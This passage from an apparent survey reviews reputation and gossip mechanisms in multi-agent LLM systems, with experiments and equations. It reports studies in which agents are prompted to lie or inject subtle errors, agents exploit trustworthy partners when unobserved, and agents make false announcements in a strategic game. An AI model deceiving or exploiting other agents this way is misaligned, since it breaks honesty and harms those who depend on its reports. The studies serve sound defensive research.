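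The weight *ω* is between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues give no values for *ω* or *δ*, but they intend the rule to let testimony adjust first-hand evidence without overwhelming it.

In the data-cleaning example, A's score for B on this reversed scale is 0.29 and C's is 0.92, ignoring the decay of old evidence. The formula gives 3.6, so A would reject C's report and lower its trust in C if the tolerance were 2. An agent that had never met B would accept the same report, because the formula would give only 1.4. The test therefore protects agents with settled opinions from false reports, but not newcomers.

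Testing reports against an agent's own opinion can also penalise honest warnings. If agent B has served agent A well and has just started to cheat, the first victims' reports will differ sharply from A's opinion. A will then reject the reports and trust those witnesses less in future.

Another weakness of the merging rule is that a witness sends its whole rating each time, not just what is new. Suppose A consults the same experienced witness after every reply from B, with *ω* at 0.2. Because old evidence decays, the witness's counts settle at a total of about 10. Each round then adds one count from A's own observation and two from the witness, so testimony eventually makes up about two-thirds of A's evidence.

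#### Results with lying agents

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All the agents ran on the same unnamed commercial LLM. To create adversaries, the researchers replaced some agents' role descriptions with instructions to lie.

| Truthful agents | Lying agents | Correct with reputation | Correct without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
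| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

Reputation raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points in a team of five with three liars, but made a difference of only two questions when there were no liars.

It is unclear how much of this came from second-hand reports, because no run removed them while keeping the first-hand ratings, and the published pseudocode updates reputations from first-hand evidence only. No run separately tested false reports about peers.

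Most of the effect may have come from the auditor rather than from testimony. A single agent running on the same model answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, so the auditor could probably spot many of the lies on its own. Testimony might matter more for work that is harder to check, where the auditor would also make more mistakes.

### ALIGN's public log

A RAPS agent asks selected peers for their ratings, whereas witnesses in ALIGN (Zhu et al., ICML 2026) broadcast their reports to everyone.

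ALIGN divides the agents into an actor, who does something, a witness, who sees it, and an audience, who can only learn of it from the witness. The witness, who in the donation game is the recipient, writes a message of fewer than 150 words in one of five tones:

| Tone | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Praising | Express gratitude and approval |
| Neutral | Describe what happened |
| Mocking | Ridicule the actor |
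| Complaint | Express mild disappointment |
| Criticism | Condemn the actor harshly |

In ALIGN, agents' reports go into a permanent public log. Before acting, an agent's model receives the log, the agent's private memory of its own encounters, and instructions to maximise the agent's long-term payoff. ALIGN doesn't calculate a reputation score, so each agent must interpret the shared reports for itself.

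Zhu and colleagues write that their instructions do not prescribe cooperation or reputation tracking. This is true of cooperation, but the prompts hint at reputation. Donors read that the recipient's message may affect how others treat the donor later, and recipients read that they can use the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. The experiments therefore test whether agents act on a reputation mechanism they have been told about.

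### When giving pays

Zhu and colleagues proved that recipients' reports can sustain cooperation in the endless donation game if γ, the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff, is at least *c/b*.

The condition follows from the alternating roles. An agent that donates now pays *c*, receives *b* as a recipient in the next round, pays *c* again in the round after that, and so on. If everyone cooperates, the total value is:

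−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − …

Each pair of terms is the previous pair multiplied by γ², so this equals:

(−*c* + γ*b*)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (−*c* + γ*b*) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that defects gives up nothing now, but future donors refuse to help it. It then has no reason to give again, so the value of defecting is 0. Cooperating is at least as good when −*c* + γ*b* ≥ 0, which means γ ≥ *c/b*.

In the experiments, the giver lost 1 and the recipient gained 5, so the threshold for γ was 0.2. Cooperation was worth about 198 when γ was 0.99, 2 when it was 0.5, and −0.5 when it was 0.1.

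#### What the theory leaves open

Even when the condition holds, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

The strategy in the gossip proof also has recipients report truthfully. Zhu and colleagues show that a recipient cannot gain by lying, since future donors look only at what others have reported about it. But because its own reports don't affect how future donors treat it, a recipient with even a small motive to lie, such as a grudge against the donor, could do so without losing anything.

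Punishing a defector can also damage the punisher's reputation. Under the strategy in the proof, an agent gives to anyone the log has never marked as a defector and refuses everyone else. A donor with a clean record who meets a known defector therefore refuses to give. The defector truthfully reports the refusal, and other agents refuse the donor from then on.

The donor would do better to give, because it would lose 1 but keep a good reputation that could be worth almost 200. If donors reason like this, the defector goes unpunished and the threat of punishment no longer sustains cooperation. The published proof does not address this case.

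The usual solution is to excuse an agent for refusing to help one with a bad reputation. ALIGN agents could do this, because the log may show what the recipient had done before. But the only witness to the refusal is the recipient, which has little reason to report that its own earlier defection justified the refusal.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran the donation game with nine LLM agents at a time, using eight models. Each run had 36 rounds, with one donation decision for each possible pair of agents, and each agent was the donor four times. In the "endless" version, the agents were told that the game would continue indefinitely, but it also stopped after 36 rounds.

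The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs. Theory predicts no giving in the first, third and fourth columns of results, but both cooperation and defection are possible in the second.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip | Endless, gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
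| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Gossip increased giving for every model in the endless game. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini followed the theory most closely, almost always giving when it could benefit them and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini gave whenever there was gossip, even when giving was a clear loss.

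Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do. The results broadly support this, but the two groups overlap. The cleanest comparison is between the two DeepSeek rows, which show the same model with its thinking mode off and on. These rows differ clearly only when γ is 0.1. Kimi-K2, which counts as a reasoning model here, gave about half the time in that condition.

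The groups also gossiped differently in the donation game, where reasoning models mostly criticised defectors and chat models mostly made neutral comments. In a second game, where both partners choose at once and then report on each other, only 42.6% of reasoning models' messages about defection and 38.2% of chat models' had a negative tone. This mildness resembles the positive gossip in RepuNet, but here the witnesses had seen a defection and had to send a report.

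#### How stable the results are

Some models behaved very differently in the second game. With gossip, LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time, compared with 94% in the donation game. In the second game, GPT-4o mini cooperated 95% of the time with gossip and 91% without it, so gossip can explain little of its cooperation.

The results also depended on the prompt, which in the main runs explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without this explanation, giving in the donation game fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 58% for LLaMA 4 Maverick, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Zhu and colleagues instead removed the agents' memory of their earlier reflections, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped giving. DeepSeek's reasoning model always cooperated in the second game and in both of these tests.

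In a simulated market with the same models, six sellers chose whether to supply high or low quality, and six buyers chose a customised product, a cheaper standard one or nothing. Supplying low quality saved sellers money. Among DeepSeek reasoning agents, letting buyers post reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%.

Agents running on o4-mini supplied high-quality products 82% of the time without reviews, and reviews barely changed this. But customised purchases rose from 27% to 72% with reviews, so the reviews seem to have mainly reassured buyers. GPT-4o mini was the most generous donor in the donation game, but as a seller it supplied high-quality products 0% of the time without reviews and only 13% with them. Its generosity evidently does not extend to every situation where cooperation is costly.

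Witnesses sometimes got basic facts wrong, even in runs without planted liars. One Qwen3 agent accused a donor of defecting and advised others not to help it, although the donor had just given. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to give. In a summary for ICML, Zhu and colleagues say safeguards are needed against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

### Labels or open messages

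Older models of reputation often reduce a report to a label such as "good" or "bad". Zhu and colleagues tested whether ALIGN's written messages add anything by replacing them with a single digit, 0 or 1. They ran one version in which all the agents were told that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one, and another in which the digits were not explained.

| Model | Written messages | Digits with agreed meaning | Unexplained digits |
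|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| **Average** | **86%** | **77%** | **43%** |

It matters whether agents agree on what a signal means. When nobody had explained the digits, one o4-mini donor reasoned that the digits could not enforce reciprocity, so it had no reason to give. Written messages avoid this problem because the models learnt in training what praise and criticism mean. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ALIGN may rely on such human-like assumptions, and suggest studying whether agents can develop their own conventions.

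There is weaker evidence that written messages work better than digits with an agreed meaning. Four of the eight models cooperated less with digits, and Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that simple labels cannot fully replace written gossip. But results varied widely between the five runs, and none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error. The other four models did about as well or slightly better with digits.

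Written messages should be most useful when an agent needs to explain why it refused somebody, because a single digit cannot give a reason. The comparison did not separate these cases from others.

They also take up more space. ALIGN puts the entire log in every prompt, which would become impractical in a large population. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages relevant to the current partner. If an agent retrieved only messages about its partner, it might see that the partner had refused three others but not that all three were known defectors.

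## One shared reputation or a private one for each observer

ALIGN agents all read the same log, but each decides for itself what the log implies about a partner. Because their conclusions may differ, the shared log does not give a partner a global reputation in the strict sense, which would require all agents to reach the same judgment.

Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be observer *i*'s assessment of agent *j*. If reputations are global, *R*(*i*, *j*) is the same for every observer, so a group of 100 agents needs only 100 scores. If reputations are private, *R*(*i*, *j*) may differ between observers, and the same group can hold up to 9,900 assessments because each agent may assess the other 99.

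Theorists of indirect reciprocity call reputations shared by the whole population "public". In their standard model, a central authority assigns the donor a new reputation after each interaction, and everyone adopts it (*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, 2021). Rapid gossip can also produce shared reputations (Pires, *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, 2025).

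### The case for each

The best argument for a shared record is that cheating one partner can hurt an agent's dealings with all the others. Suppose an agent in a market of 100 cheats every partner it meets. If its victims keep their opinions to themselves, it can cheat each of the other 99 once. But if the first victim's verdict goes into a record that everyone checks, the next partner can refuse to deal. Newcomers benefit too, since they can look up all the established agents on their first day instead of learning about them one encounter at a time.

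Private records limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. Suppose each of 100 agents misreads one encounter in twenty. If a single observer writes the shared record, all 100 hold the wrong opinion one time in twenty. If all of them watch and judge independently, about five are wrong each time, and the rest can still treat the observed agent correctly. Anyone who can alter a shared record, including a hostile rater, can also change how everybody treats an agent, whereas an attacker would have to corrupt private records one by one.

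Private records also keep disagreement visible. If half of a supplier's clients rate it 1 and the other half rate it 0, a shared average of 0.5 makes it look mediocre to everyone. The separate ratings might show that it is excellent at small jobs and useless at large ones.

### How disagreement spreads

Disagreement becomes a problem when agents judge one another by whom they refuse to help. Suppose agents help those they think good and refuse those they think bad. They all consider it wrong to refuse a good agent but fair to refuse a bad one.

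Agent B once refused, without good reason, to help somebody. A and D saw this and think B is bad, but C missed it and thinks B is good. Three more encounters follow.

| Encounter | D's view | C's view |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to help B | Fair, because B is bad. A is still good. | Unfair, because B is good. A is now bad. |
| C refuses to help A | Unfair, because A is good. C is now bad. | Fair, because A is bad. |
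| D refuses to help C | Fair, because C is bad. | Unfair, because C is good. D is now bad. |

C missed one event, and C and D disagree about all four agents as a result, even though everybody followed the same rule and nobody lied. The result would be similar if C had seen B's refusal but misread it.

Pires calls this the punishment dilemma. Without gossip, observers struggle to agree whether a refusal was exploitation or deserved punishment, and each disputed refusal creates further disagreements.

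### Why the choice of norm matters

How far disagreement spreads depends on the social norm observers use to judge a donor. Under all four norms that appear often in the literature, observers approve of helping a good agent and disapprove of refusing to help one. The norms differ in how observers judge a donor's action toward a bad agent.

| Norm | Helping a bad agent is | Refusing a bad agent is | If two observers disagree about the recipient, they also disagree about the donor |
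|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Never |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | If the donor refuses |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | If the donor helps |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Always |

Under Image Score, an observer's opinion of the recipient doesn't affect how it judges the donor, but an agent is penalised for refusing to help a known cheat. Stern Judging avoids this penalty, but observers who disagree about a recipient will always disagree about the donor too.

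A simplified version of the equations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how serious this is. Suppose every agent uses Stern Judging and helps only those it thinks good, and that observers form their opinions independently. Let *r* be the probability that a random observer thinks well of a random agent.

An observer approves of a donor only if the two agree about the recipient. Both think the recipient is good with probability *r*², and both think it is bad with probability (1 − *r*)². After a round of fresh judgements, the new value is therefore:

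*r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If *r* starts at 1, it stays there. But if a few mistakes make it start at 0.99, it falls to 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.86, 0.76, 0.64, 0.54 and then 0.50, where it remains.

At that point reputations contain no information. Observers approve of refusing to help a recipient they think is bad and of helping one they think is good, and each opinion occurs half the time. An agent that never helps therefore has the same reputation as one that always helps, so never helping is the better strategy. With a public reputation, donor and observer always agree about the recipient, so the initial mistakes do not multiply.

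*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem for the "leading eight", a group of norms that promote cooperation when reputations are public and that includes Simple Standing and Stern Judging. The paper finds that most of the eight stop being stable when observers sometimes misperceive what happened. Even when one of them evolves, cooperation may drop considerably if errors are common.

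*Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, goes further, stating that none of the eight seems able to stabilise cooperation once information is private and noisy. Errors alone do not rule out stable cooperation when everybody shares one assessment. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* identifies all the norms that remain stable under public assessment, allowing for several kinds of error.

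One possible remedy is to use graded scores instead of "good" and "bad", as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. On a scale from −5 to 5, a missed event might leave two observers one point apart, but they could still agree that an agent deserves help. RepuNet and the Beta formula already use graded scores. However, these theoretical results are about strategies that spread through a simulated population, so they may not hold for LLM agents.

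### How much gossip restores agreement

Gossip is another remedy, because agents that compare opinions can come to agree. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) worked out how much gossip this takes. In their model, as Murase and Hilbe (2024) describe it in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, agents play donation games, form private opinions and then gossip, repeating the cycle until reputations settle. Reputations range from private, with no gossip, to public, with endless gossip. Between these extremes is a critical amount of gossip at which agents agree enough to make cooperation stable.

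Pires and colleagues use the same kind of gossip, in which one agent simply adopts another's opinions. In their formula, the amount of disagreement after gossip is:

remaining disagreement = initial disagreement × *e*^(−*t*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds of gossip divided by the number of agents. In a group of 100 agents, disagreement halves after 69 rounds and falls by 90% after 230.

The formula doesn't fit the paper's description of a round as one agent copying another. An agent that copies another at random may settle some disagreements and create others. In a group of 100, each act of copying removes on average about 0.02% of the remaining disagreement, whereas under the formula each round removes about 1%. The formula fits if every agent copies somebody in each round. Halving the disagreement would then take about 6,900 acts of copying, or 69 per agent.

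Copying also leads agents to agree, whether or not they are right. If 30 of 100 agents wrongly think B is bad and everyone keeps copying at random, the whole group has a 30% chance of eventually believing it. Agents would do better to give more weight to witnesses or to those with more evidence, but for that they need to know where an opinion came from.

### LLM judgements as social norms

Pires and colleagues tested which norms LLMs apply. They gave 21 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 2, short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included an opinion of the recipient that the model supposedly already held, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". The 43,200 prompts varied the names, the wording and the kind of help. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

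The researchers then used each model's approval rates as the norm for a simulated population of 100 agents. These agents followed simple rules and were not LLMs. They either always helped, never helped or helped only those they thought good, and they tended to imitate more successful agents.

Almost every LLM approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them, with Llama 2 7B the main exception. The models differed over bad people. Most approved of helping them, and their judgments of refusing fell between Image Score, under which refusing is bad, and Simple Standing, under which it is good. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, under which refusing bad people is good and helping them is bad.

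When reputations were public and the benefit of help was five times its cost, the four standard norms produced very different amounts of cooperation:

- **Stern Judging:** about 96% of interactions
- **Simple Standing:** 75%
- **Image Score:** 51%
- **Shunning:** 24%

With private reputations, most norms led to almost no cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation of those tested when reputations were shared, but almost none when they were private, as the calculation for Stern Judging would suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to Image Score, produced moderate cooperation with both shared and private reputations.

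There is therefore no single best norm to give an LLM judge. Pires and colleagues found that newer and larger models mostly moved from Image Score towards Simple Standing, which takes more context into account. That shift helps if reputations are public but hurts if they are private.

Instructions can have a similar mixed effect. When the researchers told four models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards Image Score. For a model that started near Simple Standing, this shift would probably reduce cooperation in a group with public reputations.

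The simulation can vary the amount of gossip, but the main results compare only the two extremes, so they do not show how much gossip would restore cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm.

The private setting may also exaggerate disagreement between agents that consult the same LLM. The simulation draws each observer's judgment independently, using the model's approval rate as the probability of approval. But two observers who describe an event in the same words and have the same opinion of the recipient should usually get the same answer.

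But if one LLM writes the shared record, everyone inherits its biases. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the context of the request affected their judgments more.

### Gossip Agents: from private to global

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far opinions travel among reinforcement learners, which are small neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. These agents exchange numbers instead of written messages.

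Each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent. The system works in four steps:

1. **Observation.** An agent that sees another behave well or badly records +1 or −1. Its new opinion is *α* × old opinion + (1 − *α*) × observation, where *α* is between 0 and 1.
2. **Gossip.** The agent replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance, including itself. Wu and Silva call this distance the broadcast radius.
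3. **Reputation.** The system averages the whole population's opinions of an agent, then averages the most recent results to smooth out short-term changes.
4. **Reward.** The agent receives its payoff from the game plus its reputation.

Suppose three neighbours each have an opinion of 0.5 about B, and one of them sees B do something bad. With *α* at 0.9, the witness's opinion falls to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.35. After gossip, all three hold the average of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.45. The other two agents' opinions now reflect an event they did not see, but the witness thinks better of B than its own observation justified.

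A radius of 0 leaves each agent with its own opinions, while an unlimited radius gives all agents the same opinion, as in a shared rating system. Any radius in between produces local gossip.

#### How private the private setting is

At a radius of 0, the agents' knowledge of one another is private, but step 3 still averages the entire population's opinions of each agent, and step 4 adds the result to that agent's reward. An agent therefore loses reward if distant strangers think badly of it, even when nobody it meets has heard anything.

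The radius therefore changes what agents know about one another much more than it changes their incentive to behave well. Comparing radii is a reasonable test of how far information should travel, but it doesn't test what happens when agents have no shared reputation and each observer forms its own view of them.

#### Prisoner's Dilemma

Wu and Silva first trained 15 agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the agents formed random groups of five and played against everyone else in their group. Both players received 2 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0.

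Agents without reputations learnt to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether the radius was 5, 10 or unlimited. Wu and Silva do not report a run with a radius of 0 in this game.

They suggest that the radius mattered little because the groups changed every round, so agents soon met most of the population and had little to learn from gossip. The reward may also explain the result. Among cooperators, a permanent defector gets 3 from the game and eventually a reputation of −1, for a total of 2. A permanent cooperator gets 2 plus a reputation of 1, for a total of 3. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even if nobody treats defectors differently.

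In indirect reciprocity, by contrast, a bad reputation hurts an agent because others withhold help. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a reinforcement learner without any such bonus. Their method traces how an agent's action affects its public ratings, how those ratings affect other agents' behaviour, and how that behaviour affects the agent's payoff. The learner achieved 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, but it was the only learner in a population whose members already followed reputation rules. Several standard learning methods failed in the same game and settled on a fixed response to everyone.

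#### Harvest

Wu and Silva's second game, Harvest, shows the effect of the radius more clearly. Ten agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and not at all where none are left. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play.

An agent earns disapproval if it eats one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and approval if it stands next to such an apple and leaves it. Observers also disapprove of everyone nearby when no apples remain. Firing at an agent in good standing counts as bad behaviour, but firing at one with a negative reputation does not.

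The table summarises the results after training, from ten runs of each version.

| | No reputation | Radius 0 | Radius 5 | Unlimited radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apples per agent** | About 50 | Over 110 | Over 110 | Over 110, the highest |
| **Sustainability** | Lowest | Higher, but varied widely between runs | Higher and more consistent | Highest |
| **Equality** | High | High | High | Lowest |
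| **Peacefulness** | Lowest | High | High | Slightly lower |
| **Beam hits on agents with bad reputations** | Lowest share | Middle | Middle | Highest share |

Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect apples. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a steady harvest would score about 500. Without reputations, the score fell from about 480 to 260 during training, as agents learnt to strip the field early.

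Wider gossip thus increased the total harvest but made its distribution less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that when everybody can identify an agent with a bad reputation, that agent is repeatedly removed and has little chance to recover. The beam results fit this explanation. The judging rules probably contribute too, because attacking an agent with a bad reputation does not lower the attacker's own reputation, however many others are already attacking it.

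Local gossip kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality, so Wu and Silva consider it the most balanced option. This is some evidence that spreading a reputation to as many agents as possible is not always best.

The result depends on honest gossip, though. Every agent reports its true opinion, and listeners weight all their neighbours equally. Wu and Silva acknowledge that strategic agents might slander competitors or hide unfavourable information about themselves. With simple averaging, a wider radius would also spread false opinions further. It is also uncertain whether LLM agents, which can question a report or ask for details, would show the same trade-off.

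### How LLM agents respond to a shared record

Research on reputation among LLM agents goes back at least to 2024. Pires cites *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by Vallinder and Hughes, as evidence that artificial agents can assign reputations according to their own social norms. More recent experiments test how LLM agents behave when given a record.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did this with five small open-weight models. Two were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B), and three were reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 7B Think). Each agent played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger after seeing the stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history of its actions. In half of the trials, the agent was told in its prompt that future opponents could see its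 choice. In the other half, it was told that its choice was anonymous.

| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring strangers, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation when there was no reputation information | 60% | 20% |

Both groups therefore used the score to decide whom to help, but being observed affected them much less. A shared record may be better at directing cooperation towards agents with good scores than at making the agent reading it behave well. In anonymous trials, reasoning models sometimes defected more often against strangers with a score of 5 than against those with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues see this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners when there are no consequences.

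Jung and colleagues wrote the histories for this test in advance and scored them with Image Score, which adds a point for each cooperation and subtracts one for each defection. An agent therefore could not tell whether a stranger had defected against innocent partners or known cheats. The test also had no future opponents, so the public condition measured how models responded to being told about an audience.

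In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents in a longer game where reputation concerned honesty. In June 2026, they ran groups of 20 agents on GPT-5 mini for up to 40 turns. The agents built industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and depended on a shared biosphere. If it ran out, they all lost. The prompts also included the false claim that green energy could restore the biosphere.

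Agents could announce whether they planned to attack next turn, and whom. In some runs, they also saw how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

Adding this record reduced the share of runs that ended in extinction from 13% to 0%. The surviving share of the biosphere also rose, from 40% to 54% when the prompt did not mention lying and from 46% to 61% when it explicitly allowed lying.

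However, the record left the overall rate of false announcements largely unchanged. Agents' announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. The record mainly reduced one kind of lie, promising peace and then attacking, which was already rare at about 0.4 to 2% of announcements. Most lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced.

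It is unclear why the record helped. Agents may have learnt to ignore unreliable neighbours, but Bhandary and colleagues did not measure whether agents believed false announcements less often. The number of attacks hardly changed. Allowing agents to lie also preserved more of the biosphere, so better outcomes in this game do not necessarily come from more trustworthy communication.

The record was unusually reliable because the simulation compared each announcement with the action that followed. No agent had to decide whether a neighbour had lied, so a missed or misread event, which started the trouble between C and D, could not make two agents disagree about a neighbour's honesty.

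## How shared scores hold up against hostile agents and raters

Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply the facts behind a shared score. They can come from checked outcomes, such as whether an answer was right or a program passed its tests, or from ratings, in which other agents describe how an encounter went.

Suppose agent B sells translations. If its score depends on checked outcomes, B can raise it only by translating well or fooling the checker. If the score depends on ratings, B can also get friendly agents to praise it and give its competitors low ratings. The raters then include the agents being rated, and a false rating takes almost no effort to write.

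Checking an agent's work takes more effort than collecting ratings, because somebody has to know the right answer or repeat the work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the ERC-8004 registry, describes a compromise that matches the method to the value at risk. Client ratings are enough for low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes tasks, validators who have put down a deposit repeat the work, or the agent supplies a cryptographic proof.

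### Dividing credit within a team

A checked answer shows whether a team was right, but not which member deserves the credit. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, propose a way to divide it:

1. Each agent answers the question, usually after exchanging messages with some of the others.
2. A coordinator LLM writes the team's answer. It sees the individual answers and each agent's credibility score, which starts at 0.5.
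3. A judge LLM gives the team's answer a reward *r*, from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one.
4. The judge reads the discussion and estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's answer.

The system then updates each agent's score:

new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × *r*)

Here *η* sets how quickly scores change. An agent that contributes a lot to a wrong answer should lose the most.

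The paper's worked examples don't quite follow this formula. In one, the right answer was B and the team answered C, so *r* was −1.

| Agent | Contribution | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.484 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.361 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.403 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.456 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.514 | 0.514 |

According to the formula, the scores of agents 1 and 2 should have stayed the same and agent 5's should have fallen. The numbers fit if *η* is about 0.1 and the system first subtracts the average contribution, 0.2. Agents that contribute less than average to a wrong answer would then gain.

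The example also shows how much the scores depend on the judge. Agent 5 argued for C, the team's wrong answer, at every step. The judge still gave it an average contribution score, so it kept the highest score in the team.

When agents do not communicate, the system can calculate contributions as Shapley values instead. An agent's Shapley value is the change in the team's reward when that agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose two agents answer correctly, a third lies, and the majority answer wins, with a reward of 0 for a tie. Each truthful agent then has a value of 5/6 and the liar has −2/3, which add up to the team's reward of 1.

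This works badly with the printed update formula when the team fails. A liar's contribution and *r* are then both negative, so their product is positive and the liar's score rises. Elsewhere, the paper describes contribution as influence of any kind, helpful or harmful, so the software may use only its absolute value.

### When most of the team is hostile

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested teams of five LLM agents, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. Each team ran on one small model (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B), and GPT-4o mini was the judge.

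Giving the coordinator credibility scores raised accuracy in nearly every combination of model, test and communication pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen agents with random communication links, and from 23% to 43% for Llama agents arranged in a chain. The exception was a chain of Mistral agents answering open research questions, whose accuracy fell by 7 percentage points.

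The system here can survive a hostile majority because the three liars have no vote on the reward, even though they can outvote the two honest agents. But the scores take time to adjust. If all five agents start with equal scores and the judge blames the three liars equally after each wrong answer, then under the rule that fits the worked examples, the honest pair would outweigh the liars in a weighted vote only after 13 wrong answers.

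Another test varied the number of liars in the team from one to four. Accuracy on multiple-choice maths and statistics questions stayed at about 31% throughout, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. Ebrahimi and colleagues present this stability as a strength, but each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right.

On GSM8K, a simple majority vote also did better than credibility scores, even though most of the team was hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues blame errors in the contribution scores. Contributions to mathematical reasoning are hard to judge, so the scores sometimes gave an adversary too much weight, whereas a majority vote doesn't use them. The vote could still succeed because adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, either to avoid suspicion or because honest agents had persuaded them. They acknowledge that real adversaries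 may be more sophisticated.

The method also needs a competent judge. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini in that role, the accuracy of Qwen agents on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o mini often approved code that did not work, even though it received a reference solution and test functions. On 50 of these problems, a single Llama agent got 32% right before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores got 16% when linked in a chain and 12% when linked at random. Running the tests would presumably have been more reliable than asking an LLM to read them. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if a task needs a stronger judge, it might be better to have the judge do the task.

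### A separate record of suspicious behaviour

Credibility scoring updates an agent's score after the team has answered, so a trusted agent can still do damage on the task where it first turns hostile. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that also examines each answer before counting it.

In their example, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle *x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9, which is (3, −1). Seven honest agents get it right, and three liars answer (3, 1). If the liars have a weight of 0.9 each because of their excellent records, and the honest agents have a weight of 0.35 each, the liars win a weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.45.

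MiniRep handles each task in three steps:

1. **Analysis.** It estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the other answers and from the verdict of a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small neural network also looks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions.
2. **Aggregation.** It adjusts each agent's historical weight for the quality and risk of its current answer, then selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model, because their agreement is not independent evidence.
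3. **Update.** Once the team's answer is final, it updates each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and record of suspicious behaviour.

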